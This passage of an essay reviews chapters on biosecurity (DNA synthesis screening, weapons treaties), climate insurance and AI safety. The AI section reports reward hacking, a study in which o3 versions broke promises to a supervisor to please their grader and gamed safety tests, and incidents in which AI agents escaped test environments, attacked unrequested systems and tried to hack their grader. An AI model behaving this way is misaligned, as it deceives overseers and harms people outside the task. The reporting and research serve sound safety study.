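It is unclear whether the UN has acted on the idea of a senior coordinator. NTI describes international capacity for investigating outbreaks as divided among several UN agencies, a problem a coordinator could help with.

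### Who can buy DNA

The clearest progress is on DNA synthesis. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. When Yassif wrote, the guidelines for this screening were voluntary. The report behind her proposal, by NTI and the World Economic Forum, recommended a cheaper, standardised system that new companies could also use.

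That recommendation led to the Common Mechanism, a set of screening tools that NTI wanted every DNA provider to have. The project now has its own organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS began in February 2024 as an independent Swiss foundation and launched a consortium on screening standards in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)*. Free software makes screening cheaper, but companies can still choose not to screen.

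The US government went further on 5 November 2026, when it issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that a federal standards agency has checked. The agency will also test the suppliers. Previously, the government relied on companies to vouch for themselves. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that the software has not authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

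The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. An apocalyptic cult is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy would obstruct a cult only if suppliers applied the same checks to all their customers. Some may do so for convenience, but suppliers that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for the checks. A later administration could also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier selling to US or foreign customers, and there are bipartisan bills in both chambers.

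Other governments are working on the same problem, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty if the United States made it a condition of access to its market. This could be quicker than negotiating a treaty, judging by how slowly the Pandemic Agreement was negotiated.

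*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate buyers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not do both checks, so the plan also depends on malicious buyers not knowing which ones. Screening is one layer of protection, and Yassif herself says no single measure would be fail-safe.

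### Weapons talks and outbreaks of unknown origin

For states, Yassif focuses more on intentions. Greater openness about research would make countries less likely to mistake each other's legitimate work for a weapons programme and start their own. Stronger penalties would help deter countries from breaking the rules. A working group has spent nearly four years on ways to strengthen the relevant treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, including compliance and verification.

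After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates made progress on a mechanism for tracking scientific developments and reporting on them each year. They remained divided over trade in biological materials and technology, because some states want to ease it for peaceful purposes while others want to keep the right to restrict it. The scientific mechanism could give governments a better shared understanding of risky research, but it would fall well short of Yassif's proposal for oversight from the first funding decision to publication.

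Her remaining proposal is for outbreaks of unknown origin. NTI has developed it into a plan for a Joint Assessment Mechanism within the UN Secretary-General's office. A roster of experts from different countries would analyse data continuously and could begin investigating whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate within 48 hours of UN authorisation. The mechanism is still a proposal, and NTI is looking for governments to support it.

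Yassif suggests that such a body might have helped with the dispute over the origins of COVID-19, which continues. The WHO regards the investigation as unfinished, according to Inter Press Service's *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025). In February 2026 the WHO was urging the United States, whose government has embraced the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, to share any intelligence it was withholding. The main advantage of a new body would be speed, because investigators who arrived within days could collect evidence before it disappeared and before governments had committed themselves to an explanation. The body would not by itself gain access to a country's laboratories or intelligence files.

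### Insuring against climate disasters

In the next chapter, Browne argues that government should make more use of insurers in preparing for climate change. Insurers know how to model disasters, and they can charge customers less if they reduce their risks. But they cannot cover losses that strike everyone at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of suffering £100,000 of damage. It can expect about ten claims a year, totalling £1 million, and a premium of £1,200 per house would cover them. But if one storm damages every house, the claims come to £100 million and the premiums to only £1.2 million. The government then has to pay much of the bill as insurer of last resort.

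Pool Re, the UK's terrorism insurance scheme, keeps private companies involved by limiting their exposure. Private layers of cover pay first, and the state guarantees the losses beyond them. By 2020, those layers covered £10 billion of losses before the taxpayer had to pay, according to a Treasury report that Browne quotes. He wants the government to consider the same approach for climate risk as part of a national resilience strategy.

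The comparison with terrorism insurance is useful but imperfect, because large terrorist attacks are rare enough for a pool to rebuild its reserves between them. Climate losses are likely to recur and grow, so premiums would have to rise or the state would pay more often. Cheap cover might also encourage people to stay in dangerous places, unless prices continued to reflect the risk. Flood Re, another joint scheme between insurers and government, already existed when Browne wrote. It is unclear whether ministers have since considered a wider pool for climate disasters.

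## Making artificial intelligence safe

In *Ensuring the Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, Askell argues that people can usefully work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence even though there is no record of past losses to work from. The book's calculations about future lives depend most heavily on this technology. She aims to show that safety work could matter in the long term and that there is a case for starting now, but she gives no probability of disaster or cost per life saved. She wrote most of the chapter as a policy researcher at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out, so she was writing about an industry she worked in.

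Askell begins with how general AI is. Some technologies are mostly beneficial, like high-yield crops, or mostly harmful, like weapons, but AI could in principle do any intellectual work that people do, perhaps more cheaply. It might discover drugs, tutor children and speed up economic growth. Bad actors might use it for mass surveillance or attacks on critical systems, and it might pursue a goal in ways its users didn't intend. Askell says in her notes that language models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, could struggle to add three- or four-digit numbers. AI has since produced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026 and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke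 to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

### Influence rather than distance

Askell argues that the case for working on AI safety now depends on how much we can influence the technology today, even though its form and date are unknown. Trying to steer a powerful technology that already exists is futile if nobody can change its course, while work on one that is decades away could be extremely valuable if people can steer it now. She accepts that we usually have less influence over more distant technologies. Detailed safety work on lunar colonies, for example, would mostly be wasted today because we don't know when or how anyone will build them. She thinks AI is close enough to influence but too uncertain for detailed plans.

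In that position, she recommends gathering information and taking steps that keep options open and are good across many possible futures. For instance, a better test for dangerous behaviour is useful whether very capable AI arrives in five years or fifty, while a law written around one company's current product may not be.

This shows that distance alone is no reason to wait, but not how much influence anyone had in 2021. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023. He argues that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic was building more capable models at the time.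 Still, it is plausible that some safety research had to wait for better models, while work on measurement and regulation did not.

### Watching the technology

Askell first proposes tracking AI's progress and effects. She wants researchers to measure how quickly systems are improving, what drives the improvement, how safe the systems are relative to their abilities, and how they affect the economy and politics. She also wants governments and companies to record accidents, such as serious misdiagnoses by medical software, and deliberate misuse, though people who misuse AI try to avoid detection. Tracking is urgent partly because different jobs share tasks. Once AI can do a common task well, employers could automate parts of many occupations at once, and governments would have little time to prepare.

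In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its technology similar to what its own employees have, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot block them, but it can require METR to remove certain confidential information. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

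The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Readers would have been less likely to learn of that doubt from Anthropic alone.

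METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, gives outsiders less to go on. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust, partly because companies are competing.

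### What a system learns from its training

The second kind of step is safe development and responsible deployment. Askell calls AI systems *aligned* if their goals fit the user's intentions and society's broader limits, such as the law. She calls them *safe* if accidents are unlikely and misuse is difficult. A medical program with the right goal could still be unsafe if it misreads scans.

Neither property is easy to guarantee, because developers train modern systems instead of writing out every step, and often cannot tell what method a system has learned. Askell's example is a language model that writes children's stories. Its developers can block a list of offensive words, but this would not stop the model from writing "unattractive people should not be allowed to have children", which contains none of them. It is harder to predict how a system will carry out a more difficult task.

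Askell has continued to work on this problem at Anthropic. She wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. The document relies more on explaining values and reasons than on lists of rules, which fits the lesson of the children's story. It develops the chapter's ideas about alignment much more than those about competition.

Training can also go wrong through *reward hacking*, in which a system pursues a specified goal by means its developers didn't want. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might tamper with the tests. Askell mentions one remedy, which is to train systems to debate each other before human judges so that they learn which arguments people find compelling, though a compelling argument can be wrong.

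More recent research suggests a problem that is harder to see. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models follow their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, when its preferences conflict with what users or developers want. Ordinary tests cannot settle this, because a model that follows its grader acts just like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

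The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them further on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task. The researchers repeated this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

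| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Its 87 per cent figure was also close to the rate at which it broke the promise before the extra training. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, though its strength varied between tests.

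OpenAI had not given these versions any safety training, so the figures do not measure how often its released products break promises. But they show why a good score on a safety test can mislead, because the model may have learned what graders like without becoming aligned. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised such tests and chose the answer that would look best. This also makes Askell's first step harder, because measuring safety involves more than counting correct answers.

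Askell allows that companies may release their systems before researchers solve all of this. She defines responsible deployment as testing and releasing systems carefully, protecting them from theft and misuse, avoiding a race to the bottom on safety, and sharing the economic benefits with everyone. She argues that responsible deployment can make up for slow safety research, because companies would hold systems back until the research caught up. Safe development can also make up for weak controls on deployment, because even a system released too early would be unlikely to cause accidents.

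This is a good reason to work on both, but they can fail together, since a company in a hurry may skimp on research and testing. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm that happens before it. According to Amodei, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

### A race that neither company wants

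Askell's third kind of step deals with collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. This part of the chapter comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators set standards. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, a disaster might cost more than the company could pay, and regulators struggle to keep up. Some of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, including future generations, who cannot penalise the company.

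Competition can then push safety spending below what the companies themselves would like. Suppose two companies are building similar systems. The invented figures below are expected profits in billions of pounds, with Company A's first.

| | B invests in safety | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A invests in safety | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts corners | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B invests in safety, A earns 6 by investing too and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by investing and 3 by cutting corners. A therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut corners and earn 3 when they could each have earned 6. A minimum safety standard that applied to both companies would rule out cutting corners and double their profits. A fine of 3 would also work, because cutting corners would then earn 5 when investing earns 6, or nothing when investing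 earns 1.

Trust makes no difference in this table, but it can when the temptation is smaller. Say customers start to avoid careless companies, so that a company which cuts corners alone earns 5 instead of 8. Investing is now the better choice if the rival invests too, but a company that invests alone still loses out. If *p* is the probability that the rival will invest, investing pays when

6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

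which means when *p* is above two-thirds. Evidence that a rival is being careful raises *p*, which is one reason why Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open. The evaluators at Anthropic could supply some of that evidence. Besides trust, the paper lists four conditions that favour cooperation: larger gains when everyone cooperates, smaller losses for a company whose rival lets it down, smaller gains from letting a rival down, and worse results when everyone cuts corners.

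It is less certain that AI companies are in this position. The model assumes that coming first is valuable, but later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit money. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages may outweigh those of coming first. In her notes to the chapter, Askell also cites Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation, which found limited evidence of a race to the bottom. But Hunt adds that regulation had made it hard for aviation companies to cut corners, so the finding may not apply to a lightly regulated industry.

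People in the industry report the pressure she described. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The statement is good evidence that companies find it hard to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they have cut their safety spending as a result.

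### Pledges, lawsuits and laws

Askell suggests encouraging cooperation through shared research projects, more openness about AI development and efforts to build trust. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

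Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in two older industries. Experts generally regard the American nuclear industry's self-regulation as more successful than the chemical industry's. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. A voluntary accord lacks that support, so a company under pressure could abandon it with little penalty.

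A stronger agreement between companies might be illegal. On 18 September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow AI development after Amodei proposed it in public, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out supporting any exemption.

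In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues distinguished cooperating on safety from ending competition. Companies could agree on a minimum investment in safety and still compete to build the best product. Amodei's proposal goes further by including limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. A shared safety standard therefore looks easier to defend than a limit on the rate of progress, although a demanding standard would also slow companies down.

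Legislation can set minimum standards without rivals having to agree on them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. Such a fine might not outweigh a large gain from being first, but losing European customers could cost the company much more.

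The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the rules have a serious gap, because a dangerous system can do harm before its developer releases it.

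Governments also face collective action problems with one another. Each gains from supporting its own AI companies, while some of the harm falls abroad, for example when people use a system built in one country to mislead voters in another. Askell argues that common minimum standards would benefit every government by making accidents and misuse less likely without changing any country's relative position. That is true only if the standards slow every country about equally and each can check that the others comply. A country that is behind may expect to gain more by ignoring them, and one that is ahead may fear losing its lead. The Trump administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones, and shortly before the White House accord Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Amodei proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible",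 but warns that compliance will be difficult to verify.
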